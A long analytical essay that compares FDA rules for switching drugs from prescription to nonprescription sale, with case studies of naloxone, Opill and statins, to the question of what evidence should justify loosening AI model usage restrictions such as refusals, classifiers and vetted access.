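# What evidence should justify relaxing deployment restrictions on AI capabilities

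## Prescription drugs, nonprescription drugs and restrictions on AI

AI developers place usage restrictions on their models, which limit what the models will do and who may use them. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a company may offer its best hacking model only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Developers later loosen some of these restrictions, often because the restrictions also block a lot of harmless work. There is no agreed standard for what a developer should know before loosening one.

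Drug regulators have faced a similar decision for decades. In the United States, some medicines require a prescription from a doctor or another licensed practitioner, while anyone can buy others, such as aspirin and most allergy pills, off the shelf. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, sometimes lets a company sell a prescription drug without a prescription, a change known as a switch. The pill may be chemically identical, but users no longer need a practitioner's approval, so the FDA has to judge in advance how they will manage without it. A developer that removes a filter from a model is in roughly the same position, and can compare its decision with drug regulators' long written record of approvals, refusals and reversals (cases where a regulator put the restriction back).

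### The rule of 1951

Before 1951, US manufacturers largely decided for themselves which of their drugs needed a prescription, so two companies could sell the same drug, one by prescription and the other without. Congress ended this practice in 1951 with the Durham-Humphrey Amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The core of the test for prescription drugs is still law, and the FDA's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs; Request for Information* (2025) restates it. A drug needs a prescription if people cannot use it safely without a practitioner's supervision for one of three reasons: it is toxic or otherwise harmful, its method of use is too difficult, as with an infusion into a vein, or it needs "collateral measures", which are other steps to keep the patient safe, such as regular blood tests. A drug that meets none of these conditions may be sold without a prescription.

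So on paper, prescription status is the exception and needs a legal justification. In practice, once a drug has that status, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove it. According to the FDA's *Prescription-to-Nonprescription (Rx-to-OTC) Switches*, the agency approves a switch when it finds that the prescription requirement is not necessary to protect public health and that the drug is safe and effective for self-medication under the proposed label. The company has to supply the data for both findings.

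### What the FDA looks for in a switch

Four criteria matter most. The drug should have a wide safety margin, so that a person who takes somewhat too much, or takes it for the wrong complaint, is unlikely to be seriously harmed. People should be able to recognise and manage the condition themselves. The FDA notes that most nonprescription drugs relieve minor symptoms temporarily or treat conditions that pass on their own. The potential for misuse and abuse should be low. The label should be enough for people to use the drug without help from a doctor or pharmacist. Applications tend to be refused for similar reasons. Drug Topics' *Evolving Regulatory Criteria Fuel Rx-to-OTC Rejections* (2026) lists safety, diagnosis and consumer behaviour among the main grounds.

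The FDA (2024) relaxed the last requirement in December 2024 with a final rule that allowed an additional condition for nonprescription use (ACNU). An ACNU is a step beyond the label that a buyer must complete, such as a questionnaire.

A drug proposed for a switch from prescription to nonprescription sale has already been through clinical trials and usually years of prescription use, and the company must submit the safety reports from that period. Those data come from patients whom a practitioner examined and chose, so they are much weaker evidence about people who read the label and decide alone. The FDA often requires three kinds of consumer study to fill that gap. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label. A self-selection study tests whether people correctly judge if the drug suits them, given their own health. In an actual use study, people obtain the drug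 without a prescriber and use it unsupervised while researchers record what they do.

Not every switch needs all three. The FDA typically requires more data where less is known about how people use a drug without a practitioner. A second antihistamine for hay fever therefore needs less data than the first nonprescription drug for a condition.

### Full and partial switches, and who may apply

A switch from prescription to nonprescription status can be full or partial. After a full switch, the product is available only as a nonprescription drug. After a partial switch, only some uses, doses or groups of patients are exempt from the prescription requirement. In 2013, an oxybutynin skin patch for overactive bladder became available without a prescription for women, but men still needed one. A partial switch lets the regulator lift the requirement where the evidence is good and delay a decision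 on the rest.

The company that already holds the drug's approval normally applies for the switch. For a full switch, it can file a supplement to its existing new drug application, the dossier on which the original approval rests, but for a partial switch it has to file a new application. A different company could in principle apply under section 505(b)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *Small Business Assistance*, this route allows the agency to rely on its own earlier findings about a drug, or on published research, in place of studies by the applicant.

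In 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on this route as a way for companies that do not hold a drug's approval to seek a switch, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on Rx-to-non-Rx switches*. The company that holds the approval may have little interest in switching. Prescription products can carry higher margins, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers* (2026) reports that a switch typically ends insurance coverage of the drug. A drug could meet every criterion and still stay on prescription for years because the one company expected to apply sees no profit in switching.

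The trade group PhRMA, which represents large drugmakers, prefers to let the companies that hold drug approvals initiate switches to nonprescription status. It told the FDA, in comments reported by RAPS, that these companies have the most information about their products and are uniquely placed to decide whether a switch makes sense. They plainly do have the most information, but their financial stake makes the second claim harder to accept. A switch also affects other firms. Under FDA policy on generic drugs, when the original product makes a full switch, the makers of generic copies have to revise their labels to match, and the agency may withdraw a copy whose label no longer does.

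### The record from 2001 to 2025

The FDA publishes a list of drug switches from prescription to nonprescription status. Iamukova (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years of FDA Prescription-to-Nonprescription Switch Approvals (2001–2025)*, counted 45 entries on it, covering 30 active ingredients. Allergy and respiratory products make up 25 of the entries, or 56%. Eye products account for 11%, as do stomach and bowel products. Of the 45 switches, 29 were full and 12 were partial.

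The number is approximate, with errors in both directions. The remaining four entries are not true switches, because they are heartburn products that had never been prescription drugs under the same conditions of use. Different versions of one drug also count separately, so the antihistamine loratadine (Claritin) has eight entries. But the FDA's *Prescription to Nonprescription Switch List* now omits at least one well-known switch, the weight-loss drug orlistat, which became available without a prescription in 2007.

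Orlistat does appear in an earlier count, Fisher and Rawal's (2023) *A Detailed Analysis of the Past 20 Years of US FDA-Approved Prescription*, which also found 45 switches, but for January 2002 to August 2022 and by different rules. Thirty-seven of them, or 82%, were follow-on products, meaning a new ingredient or dosage form for a complaint that people could already treat without a prescription. Only three combined a new ingredient, a new class of drug and a new use: levonorgestrel for emergency contraception in 2006, orlistat in 2007 and oxybutynin in 2013. Both authors work for Haleon, a maker of nonprescription drugs with an interest in easier switches, and they present the small number as a problem to solve. It could equally mean that the FDA mostly approves switches where an earlier product, such as a similar hay fever spray, has already provided evidence of how people behave without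 a doctor.

### Pressure for more switches since 2025

The Trump administration has treated nonprescription sale as a way to cut health costs. In April 2025, an executive order told the FDA to recommend improvements to the process for switching drugs from prescription to nonprescription sale, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA to publish guidance to improve the Rx to OTC switch application*. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that "everything should be over-the-counter" unless it is addictive, unsafe or needs monitoring. In December 2025 the agency asked the public for ways to widen access. It also removed the director of its nonprescription drugs office, reportedly because few switches had been approved, according to Hogan Lovells' *Pros and cons of FDA's push for nonprescription drugs*. The law firm doubts that the office was the real obstacle, because companies stand to gain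 little from some switches.

Manufacturers welcomed the push and used it to ask for a lighter burden of proof. In comments described in Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* (2026), Kenvue, the maker of Tylenol, called the FDA's approach "overly paternalistic", and Perrigo complained that switches often fail over worries about how patients will behave. Perrigo suggested that the agency accept label comprehension data as sufficient proof that people can choose and use a drug correctly. That would be a large change, because it assumes that people who understand a warning will also apply it to themselves and act on it. Self-selection and actual use studies exist to check that assumption.

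In a law of 12 November 2025, Congress also gave companies planning a switch the right to request a meeting with the FDA about the evidence they will need. The law requires the agency to publish guidance on its standards by 12 May 2027, as Akin Gump's *An Overview of the Over-the-Counter Monograph Drug User Fee Amendments (OMUFA)* (2025) sets out. It also orders a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. Under the bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), the report must include figures on switches approved since October 2022, average review times, and how many applications for partial switches succeeded and how many did not. The figures on partial switches would be valuable because the FDA's public list contains only successes. The report was due on 12 November 2026. No published copy could be found in early December, though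 the GAO may have delivered one to the committees without posting it.

Few approvals have followed the rhetoric. Makary left office on 12 May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, a deputy commissioner, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026). The FDA list has no switches between 13 July 2023 and 22 May 2026, so none dates from Makary's time as commissioner. However, the list leaves out drugs that reach nonprescription sale by other routes, and a campaign that began in 2025 would take time to produce finished applications. Two switches have followed his departure, an acne gel on 22 May and a naloxone nasal spray for opioid overdose on 16 June. Both closely resemble products already sold without a prescription. After Makary's exit, Pharmacy Times expected nonprescription rulemaking to slow.

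### The kinds of restriction on AI models

Restrictions on AI models differ in how finely a developer can adjust them and how easily it can undo an adjustment.

The oldest form of restriction in chatbots is the trained refusal. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further, on examples or with rewards, to decline certain requests. The tendency to refuse is then spread over millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and the model often also refuses harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. A developer loosens a trained refusal by training the model again, or sometimes by changing the written instructions that accompany each conversation.

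A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a restricted area, such as work with dangerous viruses. As a fallback, the developer can send a blocked request to a less capable model so that the user still gets some answer. Classifiers commonly score each request and block everything above a threshold. The developer can loosen such a classifier simply by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more harmful requests as well as produce fewer false positives (harmless requests that it blocks).

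A hypothetical example shows why developers feel pressure to do this. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. Now suppose a higher threshold halves the false positives and lowers the catch rate to 90%. About 5,000 more harmless requests are answered, and so are five more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the people who sent those five requests can do with the answers, which the classifier's error rates don't measure.

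Under vetted access, the developer places fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as hospital laboratories or network security companies. The developer can loosen vetted access by admitting new groups, checking less strictly, or releasing the model to everyone without a check. Age limits are similar but use a cruder criterion. The service asks for a birth date or an identity document, or estimates age from how a person writes. The developer can loosen the limit by lowering the age or by opening a feature to users it believes are adults.

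The last form of restriction is withholding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, and everyone else sends requests over the internet. If the developer loosens this restriction by publishing the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train it to stop refusing requests. Publication cannot be reversed, because nobody can collect every copy. By comparison, a developer can restore a classifier's old threshold in an afternoon if somebody notices the need.

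A drug company has to persuade the FDA before a drug can switch from prescription to nonprescription sale, and the FDA can refuse. An AI developer usually writes the restriction, gathers the evidence and makes the decision itself. It also decides whether to plan, before loosening the restriction, what would cause it to be reinstated, who would order that and how quickly it would happen. What should a developer have to show before it loosens a restriction, and what should happen if the evidence turns out to be wrong?

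## Naloxone and Opill: testing the label, then testing behaviour

In 2023 the FDA allowed nonprescription sales of naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, and Opill, a daily contraceptive pill. Neither drug had a close nonprescription equivalent. Researchers had studied how ordinary people would manage each drug without a doctor or pharmacist. The FDA approved both drugs even though participants in each case missed some of the targets the researchers had set in advance.

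The evidence on naloxone came mostly from a test of whether people understood a label. For Opill, the FDA also had a trial in which 883 people took the pill at home, but its reviewers doubted the data.

### How researchers test a label

Nonprescription drugs in the United States carry a Drug Facts label, which lists the uses, warnings and directions in a fixed format. Researchers planning a label comprehension study first choose the messages that would do the most harm if misunderstood, such as who must never take the drug. They can leave the rest of the label untested.

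Companies follow the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), which recommends setting a target for each important message before the study begins. The target is the share of people who must understand the message, and it should be higher where a mistake is more dangerous. If a company waited for the results, it could choose a target it had already met. The 2009 draft of the guidance suggested at least 90% for the most important messages and 80% for the others. The FDA dropped both numbers from the final version, but 90% is still its usual target where the consequences are serious.

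The studies usually enrol 300 to 600 people, whether or not they are interested in the drug, because anyone might pick up the box. In a briefing document on Opill, the FDA (2023) told its outside advisers that about a third of participants should have limited literacy, meaning they read at or below the level of an American eighth-grader (aged 13 or 14). Researchers check this with a short reading test because years of schooling are a poor guide. If a study includes too few weak readers, the scores of confident readers will hide the trouble others have with the label.

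Participants keep the label in front of them, so memory doesn't matter. Many questions describe an invented person. In one of the FDA's examples, Sally is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and the participant must say whether that is okay. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so the interviewer then asks why. The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it because it sounds responsible. Researchers write down wrong answers word for word to learn which lines of the label need changing. The company can then revise the label and test it again.

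### The pass rule

The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the score, a range that allows for another sample of people scoring a little higher or lower by chance. The message passes only if the lower end of that range, not just the score itself, reaches the target.

Suppose the target is 90% and 372 of 400 participants answer correctly, a score of 93%. One common formula, the Wilson interval, gives the lower end as

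(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n is the number of participants and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here that is (0.9300 + 0.0048 − 0.0255) / 1.0096, or about 90.1%, and the message passes. If 368 people answer correctly, the score is still 92%, but the lower end falls to about 88.9% and the message fails. The FDA itself uses a slightly stricter formula, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval. Under that formula 372 correct answers also pass, but only just.

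Smaller studies need higher scores to meet the same target. With 100 participants, 96 would have to answer correctly. A company that believes in its label therefore has a reason to test it on more people. But the interval accounts only for chance. The participants are volunteers who were easy to recruit, often through market research firms, and no formula corrects for how they differ from the people who will eventually buy the drug.

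### The FDA's test of its own naloxone label

Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl kill by stopping a person's breathing. Naloxone nasal spray can restore it within minutes, but it wears off sooner than most opioids. The person may then stop breathing again, so whoever gives the spray also has to call an ambulance.

Makers of naloxone told the FDA that the need for consumer studies discouraged them from applying for nonprescription sale, so the agency wrote a model label itself and hired contractors to test it. Scott Gottlieb, then its commissioner, called this an "unprecedented step" in remarks reported by the American Hospital Association. Staff cut the prescribing information down to what a buyer needs to know in the shop and what a bystander needs to know in an emergency. The directions had five steps, each with a small picture.

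The FDA's *CONFER OMB Approval Request Memorandum* describes the contractors' work in three stages, beginning with 36 interviews to improve the draft. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* (OTC stands for over the counter) covers the last and largest stage, in which interviewers questioned 710 people between May and August 2018. The participants were 430 adults who used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 teenagers aged 15 to 17, and 140 other adults. A third of them (237) had low literacy.

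Each participant read the label on letter-sized paper. The interviewer asked them to imagine using the product on a friend and to say aloud what they would do, then asked questions about invented overdoses in a different order from the label. The researchers had set targets for eight messages. The targets were 90% for calling 911 immediately, 85% for the other steps and for the first three steps taken together, and 80% for knowing what the drug is for and recognising an overdose.

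| Message | Target | Score | Lower end of interval | Score, low literacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 91.6% | Passed |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 94.9% | Passed |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 81.4% | Missed |
| First three steps together | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 67.5% | Missed |
| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% | Passed |
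| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 83.1% | Passed |
| Use for opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% | Passed |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 87.3% | Passed |

Two messages missed their targets, including the one with the highest target, which was to call 911. On that message, 641 people answered correctly, 14 fewer than the 655 needed to pass. Of the 69 who got it wrong, 25 never mentioned calling, and the other 44 would have called only in some circumstances, for example if the friend failed to wake up. Most of those who missed the three-step target also got the 911 message wrong.

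Fixing a target in advance is of little use unless the marking scheme is fixed too, because the scores depend heavily on what counts as a right answer. The researchers accepted both "correct" and "acceptable" answers, under rules they had mostly written beforehand. Only 60.1% of participants gave a correct answer about what the drug is for; the 96.5% in the table includes acceptable answers too. If only correct answers had counted, three of the eight messages would have passed instead of six.

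The FDA accepted the label despite the missed targets. Its reviewers noted that the 911 step had been scored strictly, and that 22 of the 69 people who got it wrong did mention calling 911 when answering later questions. Counting all 22 as correct would have raised the score to 93.4%, enough to pass. However, calling at some point is different from calling at once, and reviewers who look for reasons to excuse a near miss will often find some.

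Their medical argument was better. Naloxone does no harm to someone who has not taken opioids, provided that help is on the way. If most users call 911, naloxone will save many people who would otherwise die, so the clinical reviewer thought a lower end of 88% could reasonably be accepted. The reviewer was comparing a bystander who has the spray but forgets to call with one who has no spray. The FDA asked companies to look for clearer wording on 911 but let them use the tested wording if they found nothing better. It also required them to test the instructions for their own devices.

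The agency wrote the label, designed the study and judged the result, although it assigned the review to staff who had no direct part in running the study. The first approval, for the nasal spray Narcan, came in March 2023, five years after the study. Other brands have followed, including one approved in June 2026 whose package illustrates five steps, including calling 911 after the first dose (FDA, 2026).

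In the same announcement, the agency noted that overdose deaths fell 38%, from 111,451 in the year to August 2023 to 68,632 in the year to December 2025. Nonprescription sale may have contributed, but the figures can't show by how much, because there is no comparison group that lacked access to the nonprescription spray. Community programmes were handing out naloxone under standing prescriptions before 2023, and deaths also depend on what drugs people take and how many of them get treatment.

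### Why understanding is not enough

In its 2010 guidance the FDA warned that label comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior". Participants in these studies sit in a quiet room with the label in front of them and reason about somebody else's situation. They have no pain to relieve and no money at stake. A buyer at home may skim the box, decide that a warning is meant for people in worse health, or forget a dose months later.

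The FDA relies on actual use studies to find out what buyers do with a drug. Researchers typically recruit people who might want the drug and offer it for sale at ordinary pharmacies. The participants read the package, decide whether to buy, and take the drug home. They then record what they do, usually in a diary, and researchers phone them periodically. The researchers measure whether people follow the directions, what side effects they have, and whether they stop or see a doctor when the label tells them to. They may also check whether the drug works as well as it did under prescription. The length of the study depends on how people would use the drug, so a study of a daily pill takes months.

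These studies rarely have a comparison group, so researchers can count mistakes but can't tell how many the same people would have made with a prescription. The setting is also only partly natural. Participants sign a consent form, researchers exclude anyone the drug could endanger, and keeping a diary reminds participants to take the pill. All three probably make participants look more careful than ordinary buyers.

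Naloxone does not suit this kind of trial, because most buyers would go a long time without needing it, and someone trying to revive a friend can't keep a diary. A contraceptive pill is much better suited, because people take it every day and its failures are easy to recognise.

### What people understood about Opill

Opill contains norgestrel, a synthetic hormone, and unlike most contraceptive pills has no oestrogen. The FDA approved norgestrel as a prescription pill in 1973. The manufacturer stopped selling it in 2005 for reasons unrelated to safety. HRA Pharma, a subsidiary of Perrigo, applied in June 2022 to sell it without a prescription.

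The pill's weak point is timing. The hormone has almost left the blood 24 hours after a dose, so women need to take it at about the same time every day. Anyone more than three hours late has to use a condom for the next two days. Unlike a couple who didn't use a condom, a woman who takes her pill at irregular hours may not realise that she took a risk.

The label also said that anyone who had ever had breast cancer should not use Opill, because norgestrel can make some breast cancers grow. It said that women with unexplained bleeding between periods should ask a doctor first, because the bleeding can be a sign of cancer or of a pregnancy outside the womb.

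HRA Pharma tested the label in 2021 on 477 women and girls aged 11 to 50. The target was for 90% of participants to understand each of 14 important messages, and seven messages fell short. Almost everyone understood that they should take one tablet a day (99%) and take it at the same time each day (98%). Only 83% understood that they needed a condom after a late or missed tablet, and only 71% of those with limited literacy did. The score for the breast cancer warning was 84%. Many participants confused that warning with the line below it, which told people who had had other cancers to ask a doctor.

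The FDA and the company scored some of the same answers differently. The company put understanding of the bleeding warning at 93%, while the FDA's reviewers, who read the answers one by one, put it at 86%. The FDA had also told the company to include the warning that Opill is not a morning-after pill, but the company left it out of its 14 messages. Understanding of that warning was 76%.

Women who had had breast cancer did better than the general public. HRA Pharma showed the label to 206 of them and asked each whether the pill was okay for her to use. By the FDA's count, 195 (95%) correctly said it was not, with a lower confidence bound of 91%. People may read a warning more carefully when they are at risk themselves than when they are answering questions about a stranger. But only ten of these women had limited literacy, and none of the 206 had a real chance to buy the pill.

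### The trial of Opill in use

A previous trial had ended early because its electronic diary failed. The company started again with a new supplier and ran a study called ACCESS from September 2019 to August 2021 at 25 pharmacies, ten clinics and one remote site. Staff offered the package to 1,772 people and asked whether the pill was okay for them personally. Those who said yes could buy a month's supply for $10 or three months' for $20. Adolescents at the clinics could take it home. Researchers excluded anyone who was pregnant or had ever had cancer.

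883 people used the pill, for up to 24 weeks. Each day they were to record in a diary whether they had taken a tablet, when, and whether they had taken another. They got a reminder every four days to fill it in. Nurses phoned them seven times. At the end, participants took a home pregnancy test and recorded the result.

The problems began before anyone had taken a tablet, when women decided whether the pill was suitable for them. By the FDA's count, 92 of the 1,772 participants should have ruled themselves out or asked a doctor first, and only 25 did so, or 27%. The company's figure was 66 out of 78, or 85%. Much of the gap came from women who said the pill was okay for them and then didn't buy it. The company counted that as a correct decision, but the FDA did not, because people decline to buy things for many reasons. The trial's design may have made the result worse, since it gave participants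 no way to leave, ask their doctor and come back.

Unexplained bleeding is the clearest case of a warning that people could understand and still not follow. In the label study, 86% of participants understood the warning. In ACCESS, where the wording was slightly different, 17 of the 25 women who said at enrolment that they had such bleeding and hadn't talked to a doctor about it thought the pill was okay for them. The group is small, but a gap this wide is hard to put down to chance. The gap also counts against Perrigo's later request that the FDA settle for label comprehension data.

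Anna Glasier, who spoke for the company at the FDA's public meeting, replied that most women never see a doctor about such bleeding because it usually stops by itself, according to NBC Chicago. If so, doctors were catching fewer of these cases through the prescription requirement than the FDA's objection assumed. But a woman whose bleeding is an early sign of cancer might have mentioned it while getting a prescription, and she loses that chance if she doesn't need one.

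### Doses that nobody could have taken

The FDA's reviewers compared the diaries with the number of tablets participants had received and found that about a third had recorded more doses than they had tablets. The company investigated and concluded that the cause "is incompletely understood", HBW Insight reported.

The FDA called this "improbable dosing" and thought it cast doubt on all the data about how people had used the pill. The trial was mainly meant to find out whether people would take a tablet every day without a doctor's guidance. If many participants recorded tablets they never took, some others may have done the same on a smaller scale and gone undetected because they didn't record more tablets than they had been given. The true rate of missed days could be higher than the rate recorded in the diaries, by an unknown amount.

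The count of pregnancies was more useful. Researchers express it as a Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies per 100 women in a year of use:

Pearl Index = pregnancies × 13 × 100 / number of 28-day cycles

The company counted six pregnancies, for an index of 2.2. The FDA counted nine in about 3,400 cycles, for an index of 3.4. When the FDA left out participants with impossible diaries, it lost nearly a third of the cycles but only one of the nine pregnancies, and the index rose to 4.4 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.8). People with inflated diaries may also have had inflated days of use, which would make the pill look more effective than it was. The difference may also be luck, and nine pregnancies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

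The reviewers had further objections:

- Only 14% of users had limited literacy, although the FDA had asked for at least 30%.
- The trial included few girls under 15, and in the label study 11- to 14-year-olds had scored well below adults on several directions.
- Researchers didn't exclude cycles in which a woman had no sex or also used condoms, which makes the pill look more effective.
- About 13% of American adults were obese in 1960 and 42% are now. Hormonal contraceptives tend to work less well in heavier women, and nobody had measured by how much for norgestrel.

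They concluded that the pill's effectiveness without a prescription was "unknown".

### Why the FDA approved it anyway

In May 2023 the FDA asked two of its advisory committees of outside experts, meeting jointly, whether the benefits of nonprescription sale exceeded the risks, and how the company should design another trial if the agency demanded one. Of 37 members of the public who spoke, 35 were in favour. HBW Insight's *First OTC Oral Contraceptive Has Advisory Panel's Unanimous Support* reports that Karen Murry of the FDA's nonprescription drugs office told the panel that the agency's criticism of the data should not obscure how important better access to contraception was. The panel voted 17 to 0 in favour. On 13 July the FDA approved Opill with no age limit and said it expected the pill, used as directed, to prevent pregnancy better than the methods already on sale without a prescription.

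The most important comparison was with the methods already available, condoms and spermicides, which fail more than 10% of couples within the first year of typical use. Opill's index was 4.4 on the FDA's least favourable calculation, and even the upper end of the interval, 8.8, was below 10. To reach an index of 10, the trial would have needed about 26 pregnancies, and the FDA counted nine. Without the participants whose diaries were impossible, it would have needed 18 and had eight. The diaries could be badly wrong about doses and the index would still be below 10, because a pregnancy is much harder to misrecord than a tablet.

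The FDA also had information from outside the trial. In the eight studies that supported the 1973 approval, 1,950 women had used norgestrel and the index was 2.3. Those studies fell short of modern standards, but together with decades of prescription use they made a disastrous surprise unlikely.

The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from drug companies, had other worries about Opill but no special concern about adherence if it were sold without a prescription. It told the panel that women and girls with a prescription don't always take their pills every day or at the same time either (NCHR, 2023). The useful question was how much worse adherence would get without a prescriber, which a trial without a comparison group could not have answered even if participants had kept perfect diaries.

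Delay would also have done harm. ACCESS had taken almost two years, and the trial before it had failed. About three million unintended pregnancies occur in the United States each year. Even if a nonprescription pill prevented only a small fraction of them, waiting for a third trial would have meant many thousands more. The better estimate from that trial probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

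### The case against that reasoning

The comparison with condoms is less solid than it looks. The condom failure rate is for ordinary couples over a full year. The Opill figure is for volunteers who were followed for at most six months and phoned regularly by nurses, and it includes cycles in which they couldn't have become pregnant or were also using condoms. All these differences make the pill look better. Their effect would have to be large to close a gap of more than two to one, but it can't be measured from the trial.

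Condoms are also the wrong comparison for some buyers. In ACCESS, 65% of the people who considered the pill had used an oral contraceptive before. Some of them would otherwise have gone back to a doctor for a combined pill, which is less affected by a late dose. For them, buying Opill could mean somewhat weaker protection and no medical check. Whether the switch prevents pregnancies overall depends on how many buyers would otherwise have used condoms or nothing and how many would have used a better method, and the trial was not designed to predict those numbers.

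A good average result also does little for the people who bear the risk. Women who have had breast cancer can't safely use Opill, so they don't benefit from the pregnancies it prevents in others. Eleven of the 14 people with a history of cancer who considered the pill in ACCESS said it was okay for them to use, even though the label at that time told anyone who had ever had cancer not to use it. Two of the eleven had had breast cancer, and one of them tried to buy the pill. The researchers stopped her because the trial excluded people with cancer, but a shop would not check. The FDA knew about this risk and accepted it, in part because the targeted study suggested that most women with breast cancer would rule themselves out.

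The youngest users posed a similar problem. NCHR agreed with the FDA's reviewers that nobody could generalise from ACCESS to pre-teens and young teenagers. The agency could have approved Opill for adults and older adolescents only, as it had approved the oxybutynin patch for women only. That would have matched the evidence better, since girls aged 15 to 17 understood the label about as well as adults. But it would have required shops to check ages and kept the pill from the youngest girls, who can also get pregnant and may find it hardest to see a doctor.

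The approval also affects later applicants. If a company can win approval with unreliable trial diaries because the existing alternatives are poor, the next company has less reason to spend money on getting its diaries right. The FDA has always described its targets as guides for an overall judgment of benefit and risk, and that flexibility is sensible here. It would be harder to defend for a drug that had no 50-year record, or one whose failures were less visible than a pregnancy. Most of the evidence behind Opill's approval held up even though the diaries were unreliable. If the case for the pill had depended on how many doses people took, the trial would have given the FDA almost no usable evidence.

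Opill went on sale in March 2024. As of early December 2026, I had found no published pregnancy rate for people who buy it without a prescription, and no count of buyers with breast cancer or unexplained bleeding. Sales figures can't provide these numbers, because shops don't learn buyers' medical histories or whether they become pregnant.

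## Statins: repeated refusals and a trial with an online questionnaire

Statins are pills that lower LDL cholesterol, which builds up in artery walls and can lead to heart attacks and strokes. Drug companies have tried since 1999 to sell them without a prescription in the United States, but none has succeeded. The FDA's advisers mostly accepted that the pills were safe but doubted that shoppers could tell whether they needed them.

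A woman considering Opill knows whether she wants to avoid pregnancy. High cholesterol usually has no symptoms, so a person considering a statin has to know the result of a blood test and weigh it against age, blood pressure, other illnesses and other medicines. The prescription system handles this badly too. More than 70 million Americans qualified for a statin under earlier guidelines and fewer than half took one, according to von Oiste (2026) in *Over-the-Counter Statins?*

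### How a self-selection study works

Participants in a self-selection study answer questions about themselves, whereas those in a label comprehension study mostly answer questions about invented people. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends that participants read the label and that an interviewer then ask an open question, such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?", and follow up with a neutral "Why do you say that?"

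Nobody takes the drug, so researchers can include people whom it could harm. The FDA encourages companies to recruit extra people in this group when necessary. An actual use study has to exclude them, as the Opill trial did with cancer patients.

The researchers then need to know the right answer for each participant. They can work it out from medical records and test results, or have a clinician judge the same person without knowing what that person chose. Every participant ends up in one of four groups:

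| | The drug suits this person | The drug does not suit this person |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
| Says no | C (wrong) | D (correct) |

A company can calculate several scores from these counts. One is the share of all participants who choose correctly, (A + D) / (A + B + C + D). Others are the share of would-be users who are right, A / (A + B), and the share of unsuitable people who rule themselves out, D / (B + D).

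The three scores can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 people read a label and the drug suits 100 of them. Sixty of those 100 say they want it, and so do 180 of the other 900. Overall, 78% have chosen correctly, and 80% of the unsuitable people have ruled themselves out. But only 60 of the 240 people who want the drug, or 25%, should have it. The FDA therefore wants the company to choose its main score before the study starts, based on which mistake matters most.

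Mistakes of the same type can differ in danger. Group B might include a man who is a year too young and a man taking another medicine that reacts badly with the drug. The FDA advises companies to agree with it in advance on which parts of the label define a correct choice, and to base the target on the medical consequences of a wrong choice. As in label tests, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to exceed the target.

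Researchers can count some wrong answers as correct, a practice the FDA calls mitigation. In its example, a 54-year-old says that a drug for people aged 55 and over is okay for him. When asked why, he explains that he knows the age limit and turns 55 within a month. Researchers may accept his answer, but they should write down the rules for such cases beforehand and keep records that the FDA can check.

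### Lovastatin and the CUSTOM study

Merck sold lovastatin (Mevacor), one of the earliest statins. It first applied to sell the drug without a prescription in 1999, according to RAPS's *Rx-to-OTC Switches*, at a dose of 10 mg a day. The FDA's advisers met in 2000 and turned the application down. The Tan Sheet's *Mevacor Study Comparing Rx, OTC Use Is Among FDA Panel Suggestions* (2000) reported that one adviser, William Tamborlane, suggested that Merck compare how people used the drug with and without a prescription. Bristol-Myers Squibb also tried and failed to get nonprescription approval for a low-dose statin, pravastatin.

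Merck applied again with a 20 mg dose, which resolved most of the doubts about whether the drug would be effective enough. Under the new label, the drug was for men aged 45 and over and women aged 55 and over who had an LDL level of 130 to 170 mg/dL and two other risk factors for heart disease. Shoppers had to judge correctly whether they met all of these criteria and also check a list of warnings.

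In Merck's label comprehension study, only 1% of the people who said they could start lovastatin "right away" were correct, according to an FDA review quoted in Public Citizen's *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)*. The other 99% failed at least one requirement or had a condition that the label warned about. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed the switch and had reason to pick the worst number. The scoring was also strict, since a single missed criterion made the whole answer wrong, but that alone is unlikely to explain a result as low as 1%.

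Merck also ran an actual use study called CUSTOM, in which 3,316 people looked at the drug in simulated shops and could buy it and take it for up to six months. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* gives the FDA's analysis of those who used it:

- Nearly 43% had fewer than two risk factors, so the label excluded them.
- 55% had at least one condition or other circumstance that the label warned about.
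- 33% did not know their LDL level when they first came in.
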